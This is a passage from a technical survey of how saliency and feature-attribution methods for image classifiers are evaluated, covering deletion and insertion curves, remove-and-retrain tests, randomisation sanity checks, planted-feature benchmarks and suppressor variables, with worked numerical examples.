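*RISE* introduced the two standard tests of this kind for images. The *deletion curve* plots the model's probability for a class as pixels are removed, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and a smaller area under the curve indicates a better explanation. The *insertion curve* starts from a blank or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. These tests were an alternative to comparing heatmaps with human-drawn boxes around objects.

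Suppose a score is the sum of four contributions, 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Deleting the features one at a time gives:

| Order of deletion | None deleted | One | Two | Three | All | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest first | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.3125 |
| Smallest first | 1 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6875 |

Each deletion covers a quarter of the horizontal axis, and straight lines join the points. The first area is therefore ¼ · (½ · 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.05 + ½ · 0) = 0.3125. Random orders have an average area of 0.5. For insertion the two areas swap, so the correct order has an area of 0.6875.

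The lowest deletion area that any order can reach here is 0.3125, and this minimum varies with the model and input. In the running example, f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, 2·x₁ + x₂), the output at (1, 1) stays at 1 after the first deletion and drops to 0 after the second, whichever cue is deleted first, so every attribution gets a deletion area of 0.75. The curves also depend only on the order of the scores, so an attribution of 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22 would get the same area as the true contributions in the table.

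### The problem of unfamiliar images

Deletion creates off-distribution inputs, so the classifier's score may fall even if the evidence for the class is still there.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Retraining recovered all but 13 of the 76 percentage points, so most of the fall occurred because the original network had not been trained on such images.

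*ROAR*, short for "remove and retrain", computes an attribution for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the modified images. The better the attribution, the lower the new network's accuracy should be.

Hooker and colleagues used a small artificial problem to show why retraining helps. They generated data with 16 features, of which 4 were informative, and deliberately ranked those 4 last, the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly as features were removed, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones remained.

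"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tested 18 attribution methods and variants on three image collections, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels and training five networks for each setting. Raw gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a simple edge detector or choosing pixels at random, and often did worse than random. SmoothGrad did not improve their results, although it needs many more gradient calculations. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random. Both tended to remove whole objects, whereas the other methods removed scattered pixels.

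### What retraining measures

ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network, not of the network that the attribution was meant to explain. Suppose two features are always equal and the original network uses only the first. After ROAR removes the first feature, a new network can learn to use the second and lose no accuracy. A correct attribution would get the same result as one that credited the unused feature. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this redundancy and recommend testing many levels of removal, since accuracy should drop once all the copies are gone. The drop would show that the features carry information, but not which copy the original network used.

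Retraining also lets the new network learn from the shape and position of the gaps. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that predicts whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution highlights the object, so ROAR deletes it. The new network can still predict the side from the position of the gap, so its accuracy stays high and the good attribution gets a bad score.

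Rong and colleagues express this in terms of shared information. Write C for the class, M for the mask of deleted pixels and x′ for the altered image. The information about the class that the altered image still contains is

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The first term is what the remaining pixel values add once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is what the mask's shape reveals. The third offsets the second if the mask is hard to make out in the altered image. In the left-right example, the pixel values add 0 bits and the mask reveals 1. If the gaps are plain grey, the mask is fully visible and the third term is 0, so the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the gaps were undetectable, the third term would be 1 and the total would be 0.

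The *ROAD* ("remove and debias") test makes the gaps hard to see by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. With this filling, rankings of attribution methods depended much less on whether the most or the least important pixels were removed first, a choice that had previously led to contradictory results. Retraining the model also made little difference, so ROAD skips it, which saves up to 99% of the computation.

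*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes another approach, which is to train a separate proxy network on images with randomly masked pixels. Masked pixels are then part of the proxy's training data, and because the masks are random, they carry no information about the class. But the proxy is a different network from the one under study.

ROAR and ROAD are both biased towards blurry maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) demonstrated this by erasing parts of bird photographs in two ways, neither of which used any information about the network. Accuracy after retraining was 71.0% when half the pixels were erased at random, but 28.2% when a single random rectangle of the same total size was erased. A rectangle can hide a whole head or wing, which is harder to guess from the surrounding pixels than scattered pixels are.

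They then blurred finished attribution maps before running the tests. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. Yet it improved the mean score in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD. ROAD may be especially prone to this effect because it fills removed pixels from their neighbours, which nearly restores the original picture when the gaps are isolated.

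This bias may explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which removed whole objects. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar effect on a collection of small photographs, where smoothing alone brought one method's ROAR results level with those of Grad-CAM. A blurred map may well be better at showing which region of a photograph carries information about its class. But that information is a property of the data, and the network may have used only part of the region.

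### Infidelity and stability

Deletion and insertion ignore the size of the scores. *Infidelity* takes it into account by asking whether the scores predict how much the output will change. If I is the amount subtracted from the input and a the attribution, infidelity is the average of

(a·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

over some distribution of I, and lower is better. The result depends on that distribution. In the running example at (1, 1), small random changes leave the output at 1. The gradient's scores of (0, 0) predict this perfectly, while the (2/3, 1/3) of integrated gradients predicts changes that do not happen. If I instead removes both cues at once, the output falls by 1. Now (2/3, 1/3) is exactly right and (0, 0) is wrong by 1.

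*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), which introduced infidelity as a measure, shows that many existing methods each minimise it for a particular kind of change to the input. A low value therefore means that a method suits the changes the tester chose.

The same paper proposes a measure of stability, defined as the largest change in the attribution when the input moves by at most a distance r. This measure is also called sensitivity, but it is unrelated to the axiom of that name. Low values are desirable because two nearly identical images should usually get similar explanations. But a method that returned the same map for every image would score perfectly. An unstable attribution can also be accurate. In the running example, the gradient jumps from (2, 1) to (0, 0) where the output reaches its ceiling, because the slope changes there. The right amount of smoothing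 can improve both infidelity and stability.

### Two large comparisons

The largest comparison of attribution methods for vision models is LATEC, presented in 2024 by Klein, Lüth and colleagues in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. It applies 17 methods to photographs and other flat images, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds, with three datasets and three network designs for each type of data. Klein and colleagues scored the resulting 326,790 saliency maps with 20 metrics, of which 11 concern faithfulness, 6 stability and 3 simplicity.

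These are some of the ranks for flat images, where 1 is best and 17 worst. IROF is a deletion test that removes whole segments of the image instead of single pixels:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | IROF | ROAD | Infidelity | Mean of all 11 faithfulness ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SHAP | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 12 | 4.8 |
| Expected gradients | 1 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 11 | 5.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 5 | 1 | 6 | 12 | 8 | 7.5 |
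| LRP for transformers (Chefer and colleagues) | 4 | 6 | 16 | 1 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 11 | 12 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8.0 |
| LIME | 17 | 17 | 12 | 10 | 16 | 14.7 |

ROAD ranks the transformer version of LRP first, while IROF ranks it second to last. Such disagreement is widespread. Klein and colleagues tested whether the faithfulness metrics ranked each method more consistently than random numbers would. For two-dimensional images, they did so in 44% of cases on average, ranging from none for occlusion to all for expected gradients.

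LATEC recommends expected gradients as a first choice because it ranked high for both faithfulness and stability. The evidence is strongest on two-dimensional images, but on point clouds the method's mean faithfulness rank was 8.0 out of 14, which is about average. LATEC only ranks methods against each other, so the best one could still be unfaithful. It also found that adding SmoothGrad or VarGrad to other methods brought no substantial gain in faithfulness, which contradicts a central finding of ROAR.

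In 2026 Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, compared 11 methods on three networks: ResNet-50, which is convolutional, the transformer ViT-Base, and the image half of CLIP. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten collections of medical images, including blood cells, skin lesions and ultrasound scans. They scored only images that the network had classified correctly. The supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* gives these results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

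| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.630 | 0.165 | 0.081 | 0.575 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.564 | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.773 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.320 | 0.055 | 0.083 | 0.350 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.279 | 0.038 | 0.082 | 0.363 |
| Occlusion | 0.248 | 0.073 | 0.090 | 0.000 |
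| Raw gradient | 0.187 | 0.086 | 0.087 | 0.477 |

Of the 11 methods, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score and the worst deletion score. SmoothGrad had the best infidelity score and the worst sensitivity score, while occlusion had the worst infidelity score and the best sensitivity score.

The type of image mattered too. With a ResNet-50 trained on images of blood cells, Grad-CAM had the lowest insertion area of the 11 methods, at 0.099. In Kowsar and colleagues' overall ranking, SmoothGrad came first on ResNet-50 and second to last on ViT-Base. Occlusion came first on CLIP, although CLIP and ViT-Base have the same basic design. They conclude that people should consider both the network and the type of image when choosing a method.

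That conclusion fits the raw scores, but the overall ranking is less reliable. The main table gives Grad-CAM an average rank of 2.67 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but the average calculated from the supplement's scores is 4.50. Two of the six metrics match each other to three decimal places for every method, so the ranking in effect counts one measurement twice. According to the supplement, ResNet-50 also assigned almost every image to a single class on two of the medical datasets.

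The infidelity and sensitivity results also need careful interpretation. Kowsar and colleagues rescaled every map to between 0 and 1 before scoring it. This discards the sign and size of the attributions, which infidelity is supposed to test, and may help explain why the infidelity values are so close together. They explain occlusion's perfect stability on ResNet-50 by its fixed sliding window, but occlusion had a sensitivity of 0.467 on ViT-Base with the same window.

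### Why the rankings differ

Deletion and insertion test different parts of the model's behaviour. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) points out that the first few steps largely determine both scores. In deletion, the images at those steps are close to the original photograph, while in insertion they are close to a blank or blurred image. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) adds that sharp maps tend to do well on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion, where surrounding detail helps the network recognise the object. This would explain Grad-CAM's opposite results on ResNet-50. Both papers prefer deletion because it stays closer to the image being explained, though this preference favours the method introduced in the second paper, which does best on deletion.

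Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that such disagreements are mostly not measurement errors. An attribution does not come with a statement of what it claims about the model, and each metric supplies a different one. They sort eight metrics into three groups according to the claim:

- The scores predict or track how much the output changes (infidelity).
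- The output depends on the highlighted features (deletion tests).
- The highlighted features are enough to support the output, or the others hardly matter (insertion).

Two metrics for text show how the claims conflict. *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in the score when the highlighted words disappear, and *sufficiency* is the fall when only those words remain. Suppose a film review gets a "negative" score of 0.6 if it contains "awful" or "terrible", plus 0.4 if it contains "boring", and it contains all three. One explanation highlights "awful" and another highlights "boring":

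| Highlighted word | Fall when the word is removed (higher is better) | Fall when only the word remains (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "awful" | 0 | 0.4 |
| "boring" | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency rank "boring" and "awful" differently, and both rankings are correct. "Boring" ranks higher on comprehensiveness because "terrible" makes up for the loss of "awful", while "awful" ranks higher on sufficiency because it supports more of the model's score by itself.

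Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on what the explanation is for. Their example is American lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed naming the factors with the largest Shapley values, measured against the profile of an approved applicant. These values divide the difference in score among all the factors. But the notice is also meant to help people improve their applications, and a lender with that goal might test what happens when only the named factors change.

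A method that agrees better with human annotations can score worse on deletion and insertion tests. Using an object detector for photographs, Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao (2025), in *ODExAI*, found that G-CAME put its brightest point on the right object 96.13% of the time, against 88.49% for D-CLOSE. But when they subtracted the deletion area from the insertion area, D-CLOSE scored higher, at 0.863 against 0.549 for G-CAME.

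### Optimising for the test

In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) trained a system to produce a large insertion area. Their method, Ra-NEM, leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second network to score every pixel from the classifier's internal activations.

Their version of the insertion area for an image with d pixels is

(1/d) · Σₖ c(k)

where c(k) is the probability of the original class when only the k highest-ranked pixels remain. Because this is an average over k, training can pick a k at random at each step, keep the top k pixels and adjust the scoring network to raise the probability. A hard cut-off between kept and removed pixels has no useful gradient, so Ra-NEM uses a smooth approximation when it calculates one. The removed pixels become black, blurred or random noise, chosen afresh for each training image.

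Møller and colleagues trained the scoring networks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested them on 1,000 others. They subtracted the deletion area from the insertion area and averaged the result over four classifiers. Ra-NEM scored 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE, 0.374 for integrated gradients and 0.294 for raw gradients. It came first on three classifiers but fifth on VGG-16, where RISE beat it by 0.139. Ra-NEM was very fast because it needs no optimisation or repeated masking for a new image.

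The score depended on how the test replaced the removed pixels. On one classifier, Ra-NEM scored 0.466 with black pixels and 0.261 with blurring, but it outperformed RISE and integrated gradients in both cases.

These results show that Ra-NEM has learned to find pixels in new photographs that keep the class probability high when the rest of the image is black or blurred. They are weaker evidence that those pixels were responsible for the original prediction, because the training used the same kinds of filling as the test, and the scoring network could have learned to exploit the classifier's responses to off-distribution images. Møller and colleagues also measured how much of an image they had to black out to change the predicted class. Ra-NEM did well, needing 16.8% on ResNet-50 against 24.2% for RISE, but this is another removal test and has the same weakness.

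Even a perfect optimiser can't always produce a ranking that is right at every level of removal. Suppose a score is 0.5 if cue A is present and 1 if B and C are both present. The best single cue is A, but the best pair is B and C. By the formula above, ranking A first gives the same insertion area as ranking it last, although the two rankings give opposite accounts of its importance. Møller and colleagues assume in their proof that this never happens, and accept that the assumption is arguably unrealistic for many models.

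*Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) includes the insertion and deletion metrics in the training of the classifier itself. This could make the classifier easier to explain. But the scores can also improve because the classifier has learned to respond more predictably to masked images, so they can no longer be used to compare explanations of the same model.

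## Tests in which the right answer is known

Removal tests have no correct explanation to compare a map with. To get closer to one, researchers can either randomise a network's weights, which should change any explanation of what it had learned, or plant a feature in the training data that the network must use to do well.

### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two randomisation tests. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting at the output. At each stage they compared the new saliency map with the original. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 stages.

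In the other test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images. The network could do this only by memorising the images, and on new images it was no better than guessing. A map that looks the same for this network as for one trained on the true labels cannot show how images relate to their labels.

They measured similarity partly by rank correlation, with and without the signs of the scores, and partly by *structural similarity* (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. The raw gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Grad-CAM's pass is not entirely clear, since its SSIM scores on Inception v3 stayed close to those of the two methods that failed.

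For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation of signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but a person could still make out the bird in the maps. This happens because both methods multiply by the input. Suppose four pixels have values of 0, 0, 1 and 1, and two networks have gradients of (0.9, 0.2, 0.6, −0.4) and (−0.5, 0.7, −0.3, 0.8). The products are (0, 0, 0.6, −0.4) and (0, 0, −0.3, 0.8). The nonzero scores have opposite signs, but in absolute value both maps are dark on the left and bright on the right, like the image.

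Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that uses no trained model. Even the raw gradient of an untrained network can pick out edges. In a network with a single convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. That pattern stays the same across a uniform patch of sky and changes at the outline of a bird.

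### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie and Zhang (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, conclude that guided backpropagation and deconvolution partially recover the input image, regardless of the network's decision. A network with one hidden layer of random weights shows how this can happen. Hidden unit i, with weights wᵢ, is active for an image x if wᵢ·x > 0, which means that its weights partly match the image.

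- The gradient is the sum of vᵢ·wᵢ over all active units.
- Guided backpropagation gives the same sum, but only over active units with a positive vᵢ.

If the weights vᵢ are random, about half are negative, so the terms of the gradient mostly cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation removes the negative terms, so the rest don't cancel. With many units and normally distributed weights, the average wᵢ of the active units is proportional to the image x. Choosing another class selects a different half of the units, but their average is still proportional to x. In a convolutional network, each unit covers a small patch, so the same thing happens in each patch.

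### Objections to the randomisation tests

The task can also make a good map for a trained network resemble the map for a random one. In a photograph of a single handwritten digit, for example, the digit is the only thing to highlight. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label.

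Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks. For the espresso and baboon, its map for the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while its map for a random network highlighted both. Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye and tested only guided backpropagation and the raw gradient. Their results refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the network, but do not show when a user can rely on the method. They agree that an explanation must depend on the model, but worry that a well-designed version of the test gives no reason to prefer either method, because both pass it.

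Results also depend on the type of network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested four methods on three networks that locate objects in photographs. They scored by eye how much the maps changed when the weights became random. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, the two versions of guided backpropagation scored 1 and the two versions of integrated gradients scored 5. Guided backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0 because that network has no ReLUs, so the method's special rule never applies and the method reduces to the ordinary gradient.

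Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the similarity measure. SSIM multiplies a comparison of average brightness by

(2·σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, this factor is 1 for identical maps and about 0.005 for unrelated noise. A method that returned random numbers would therefore pass easily. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so part of the raw gradient's success may have nothing to do with its sensitivity to the weights.

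Binder and colleagues also argue that a correct explanation should stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomised. If the output of the lower layers does not depend on a pixel, no choice of weights above them can make the network's output depend on it. A similar effect appears in the running example, f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2·x₁ − x₂), when the output layer's weight of −1 is replaced with a random number v. The gradient at (0.2, 0.2) becomes (−2v, −v). The first score is always twice the second, so a test that ignores sign and scale would find no change, although the gradient is correct for every v. Connections that skip layers can also limit the effect of randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, which has such connections, the logits before and after were still clearly correlated.

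Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP also scored better than the raw gradient and integrated gradients when Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image with blurred patches. Such tests have their own faults, so this result doesn't show which ranking is right. The argument about lower layers also can't be used to defend a method whose maps stay the same after every layer is randomised, as happened with guided backpropagation on Inception v3.

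### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many explanation methods produce plausible explanations of random networks. In one demonstration, it used a version of the language model BERT with entirely random weights. Several of the model's internal values were correlated with whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative, and a simple classifier trained on those values predicted the sentiment with some success. Correcting for the number of comparisons should remove the correlations. A harder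 case is a result that is far better than chance but no better than the same method achieves on a random network.

The paper's remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and to test it against alternatives. Suppose a classifier reads some property from a trained network's internal values with 80% accuracy. An investigator can repeat the analysis on B random networks and count the number k that do at least as well. The p-value is then

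(k + 1) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If three of the 20 reach 80%, the p-value is 4/21, or about 0.19, and the result is weak evidence of anything the trained network learned. Other comparisons can answer different questions, such as randomising one block of layers to test whether a finding depends on that block.

Random networks can't solve what *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* regards as the deeper problem, which is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same evidence. It proposes that researchers state which questions q an explanation should answer, which explanations e they will consider, and how they will measure error. The quality of an explanation is then its average error,

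L(e) = average over q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

and the task is *identifiable* if only one explanation has the lowest error. Suppose an investigator checks the running example only at (0, 0) and (1, 1), where the outputs are 0 and 1. "Only x₁ matters", "only x₂ matters", "both are necessary" and "either is enough" all fit perfectly. Adding (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the output is 1, leaves only "either is enough". If the extra questions are unavailable, the honest result is the list of four.

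This is a framework, not a new method. Researchers can still choose questions that favour the explanation they prefer, and the only requirement is that they report their choice. The framework is modestly useful for finding faults, since most published saliency maps in this field come with no comparison to a random network.

### Planting the deciding feature

A planted feature provides a right answer only if the network uses it. A network that can recognise cancer may not use a watermark, even if it appears on every cancer scan. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, dealt with this by changing the labels as well as the images. They took photographs of two similar bird species and gave each photograph one of two labels at random. They then altered only the photographs with the positive label, for example by adding a watermark.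 The species no longer predicted the label, so a network had to use the alteration to do much better than guessing.

The researchers trained 100 networks on images with five kinds of alteration, and 70% of the networks reached an accuracy above 95%. For these networks, almost all the attribution should fall in the region where the alteration could appear. SHAP did best of the five methods, but where that region covered 40% of the image, SHAP gave it only 69% of the attribution on average, compared with the 40% it would get from a random map.

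The methods also worked better when the watermark was present than when it was absent. A network can predict the negative label because the watermark is missing, and a good map should then highlight the empty place where it would have been. LIME, for example, cannot add a missing watermark, though it can easily hide an existing one.

In a further test, Zhou and colleagues kept each original label with probability r, so that the bird regained some value as evidence. Shapley's formula then limits how the credit for a perfect network's accuracy can be divided. Accuracy starts at 0.5 with no information and reaches 1 with the planted feature. If the planted feature comes first, it adds 0.5. If it comes after the bird, which alone gives an accuracy of at most r, it adds at least 1 − r. Its average share of the total gain is therefore at least

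½ · (0.5 + 1 − r) / 0.5 = 1.5 − r

With r = 0.7, the planted feature should get at least 80% of the attribution. SHAP's attribution to watermarks fell as r rose, as expected, but its attribution to the other alterations did not. The comparison is imperfect because the minimum is based on accuracy over many images, while SHAP divides individual predictions among features.

The same approach shows that attention can fail to single out the words a model relies on. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A recurrent network learned to tell the two classes apart with over 97% accuracy, but the articles, which made up 7.9% of the text, received only 8.6% of the attention.

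### Synthetic images and hand-built networks

Drawing the images from scratch gives an experimenter more control. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) generated 50,500 pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. They could remove a part without leaving a grey patch. The training set also included birds with missing parts, so pictures with parts removed were not off-distribution.

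The researchers measured each part's importance by how far the logit fell when they removed it, and compared this with the importance the explanation method attributed to the part. Across 24 combinations of network and method, the methods were generally poor at ranking the parts, often finding the important ones without showing which mattered most. Among the methods that worked on all three standard networks, integrated gradients did best on average, but the order of the methods changed from one network to another.

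The right answer in this test is an occlusion score. In the running example, occlusion's (0, 0) would therefore be correct and integrated gradients' (2/3, 1/3) would be wrong. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a simplified model in which each part acts separately. Their pictures remove the problem of unfamiliar inputs but do not resolve the disagreement about what an attribution should measure.

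Some benchmarks rely on a person's idea of the right answer. Tjoa and Guan, in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, drew simple cells in ten classes and heatmaps marking the features that distinguish the classes, such as a bar across a round cell. They admit there may be no unique way to draw these heatmaps. A network might also tell the classes apart by something else, such as the total amount of one colour, and an accurate heatmap would then get a low score.

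*BEAM* (Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues, 2027), a conference paper presented in August 2026, uses a network built by hand, so the exact contribution of every pixel is known. Common attribution methods made systematic errors on it. They highlighted every instance of a pattern when only some affected the output, and did not show when the absence of a feature had decided the class. They also misrepresented nonlinear relationships and were not equally accurate for positive and negative contributions. Zhou and colleagues found the same problem with absent features in trained networks, so it is probably not caused by the design of either study.

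### Finding a fault that nobody has described

People often use saliency maps to look for *spurious features*, which predict the label in the training data but have no real connection with the task. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) used pictures of dogs and birds in which the background perfectly predicted the animal, and treated the background as the correct explanation. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on these pictures could also achieve high accuracy from the animal alone, so a map that highlights the animal may be right. They make a similar criticism of *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), which reports that some methods are especially likely to credit irrelevant features.

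Users in the 2020 experiment also had the advantage of knowing which fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when users don't know. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and linked one class to a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then added the feature to other images, and counted a network as faulty if its prediction changed to that class more than 85% of the time and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

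These are the SSIM scores for networks that estimate age from hand X-rays, with the hospital tag as the spurious feature:

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on a tagged image, and a map showing only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network on a tagged image, and a map showing only the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
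| Faulty and sound networks on an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps can confirm a suspicion about a visible tag. The second row is the most damaging, because the maps also highlighted the tag when the network did not rely on it. Guided backpropagation has the highest score in both rows, as expected of a method that tends to redraw whatever is in the picture. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who knew about it.

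The third row represents a user who has only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this user, but the numbers are hard to interpret. By their rule of thumb, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so three of the methods gave noticeably different maps for the two networks. But two sound networks trained separately might differ just as much, and noisy maps get low SSIM scores anyway. In practice, a user inspecting one network has no sound copy to compare it with.

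They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among participants who did not know about the spurious feature, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 4 without an explanation. It fell to 3 with SmoothGrad, with the concept method TCAV, or with a list of influential training images. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. When participants knew about possible spurious features, only those using TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2.

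*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious features after all. It proposes a way to measure this effectiveness and compare it across types of explanation. The dispute is partly about what counts as detection. A statistical difference between the explanations of faulty and sound networks shows that the explanations contain information about the fault, but not that a person would notice it.

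These tests assume that the model's builder is not trying to mislead anyone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that saliency-map explanations can be manipulated, and that people can build models that produce misleading ones.

### Features that help without carrying information

Even a faithful attribution can lead a user to suspect the wrong feature. A *suppressor variable* has no statistical connection with the target, but it helps a model remove noise from another feature. Suppose y is the quantity to predict and d is an unrelated disturbance. The model sees only

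x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d

In one example, the inputs are x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d, where d is independent of y. The best prediction is f = x₁ − x₂, which equals y exactly. The model needs x₂ to remove d from x₁, although x₂ alone gives no information about y. If y = 1 and d = 2, the input is (3, 2) and the output is 1. With a baseline of zero, gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give (3, −2). The score for x₂ correctly describes the model, since replacing x₂ with 0 would raise the output from 1 to 3, but it does not mean that x₂ alone is evidence about y.

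A watermark over part of an animal could act as a suppressor if a network uses the part of the watermark that doesn't overlap the animal to correct the pixels underneath the rest. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, point out that "fixing" such a network could make it worse. They recommend examining the model alongside a separate test of each feature against the target. In the example, x₂ has a weight of −1 in the model and a correlation of zero with y, and together these identify it as a suppressor. An attribution alone cannot distinguish it from a spurious feature. Deletion tests don't help either, because removing a suppressor makes the prediction worse.

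### Salience and usefulness

In 2019, researchers used LRP to explain a classifier of horses and cars, and the map highlighted a photographer's watermark that appeared mainly on one class. Many people took this as proof that attribution can uncover a network's shortcuts. Clark and colleagues tested whether LRP would have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had not relied on it.

One test used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs, with networks trained under three conditions. In the *confounded* condition, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the *balanced* condition, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the class. In the third condition, there were no watermarks. The confounded networks clearly used the watermark. On a measure of accuracy where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.92 on confounded images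 and 0.79 on balanced ones. The balanced networks scored 0.89 on both.

The attributions barely reflected this difference. With any of the three kinds of network, the watermarked area typically received about twice the average attribution per pixel if the watermark was there, and about the average if it was not. For the confounded and balanced networks, the table shows how much of the variation in these scores each factor explained:

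| Method | Whether the test image had a watermark | Whether the watermark predicted the class in training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 70% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP, a form of expected gradients | 68% | 2% |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 70% | 3% |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 67% | 3% |
| Edge detector, which uses no network | 39% | 0% |

A network that relies on a watermark should produce different maps with and without it, so a high figure in the first column isn't a fault in itself. The problem is in the second column, where maps for the networks trained without watermarks place even more attribution on the watermarks than maps for the confounded networks do. Someone looking at these maps would have little chance of telling whether a network had learned the shortcut. The attribution in the second column could be partly legitimate, since an unfamiliar mark can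 disturb a network that has never seen one.

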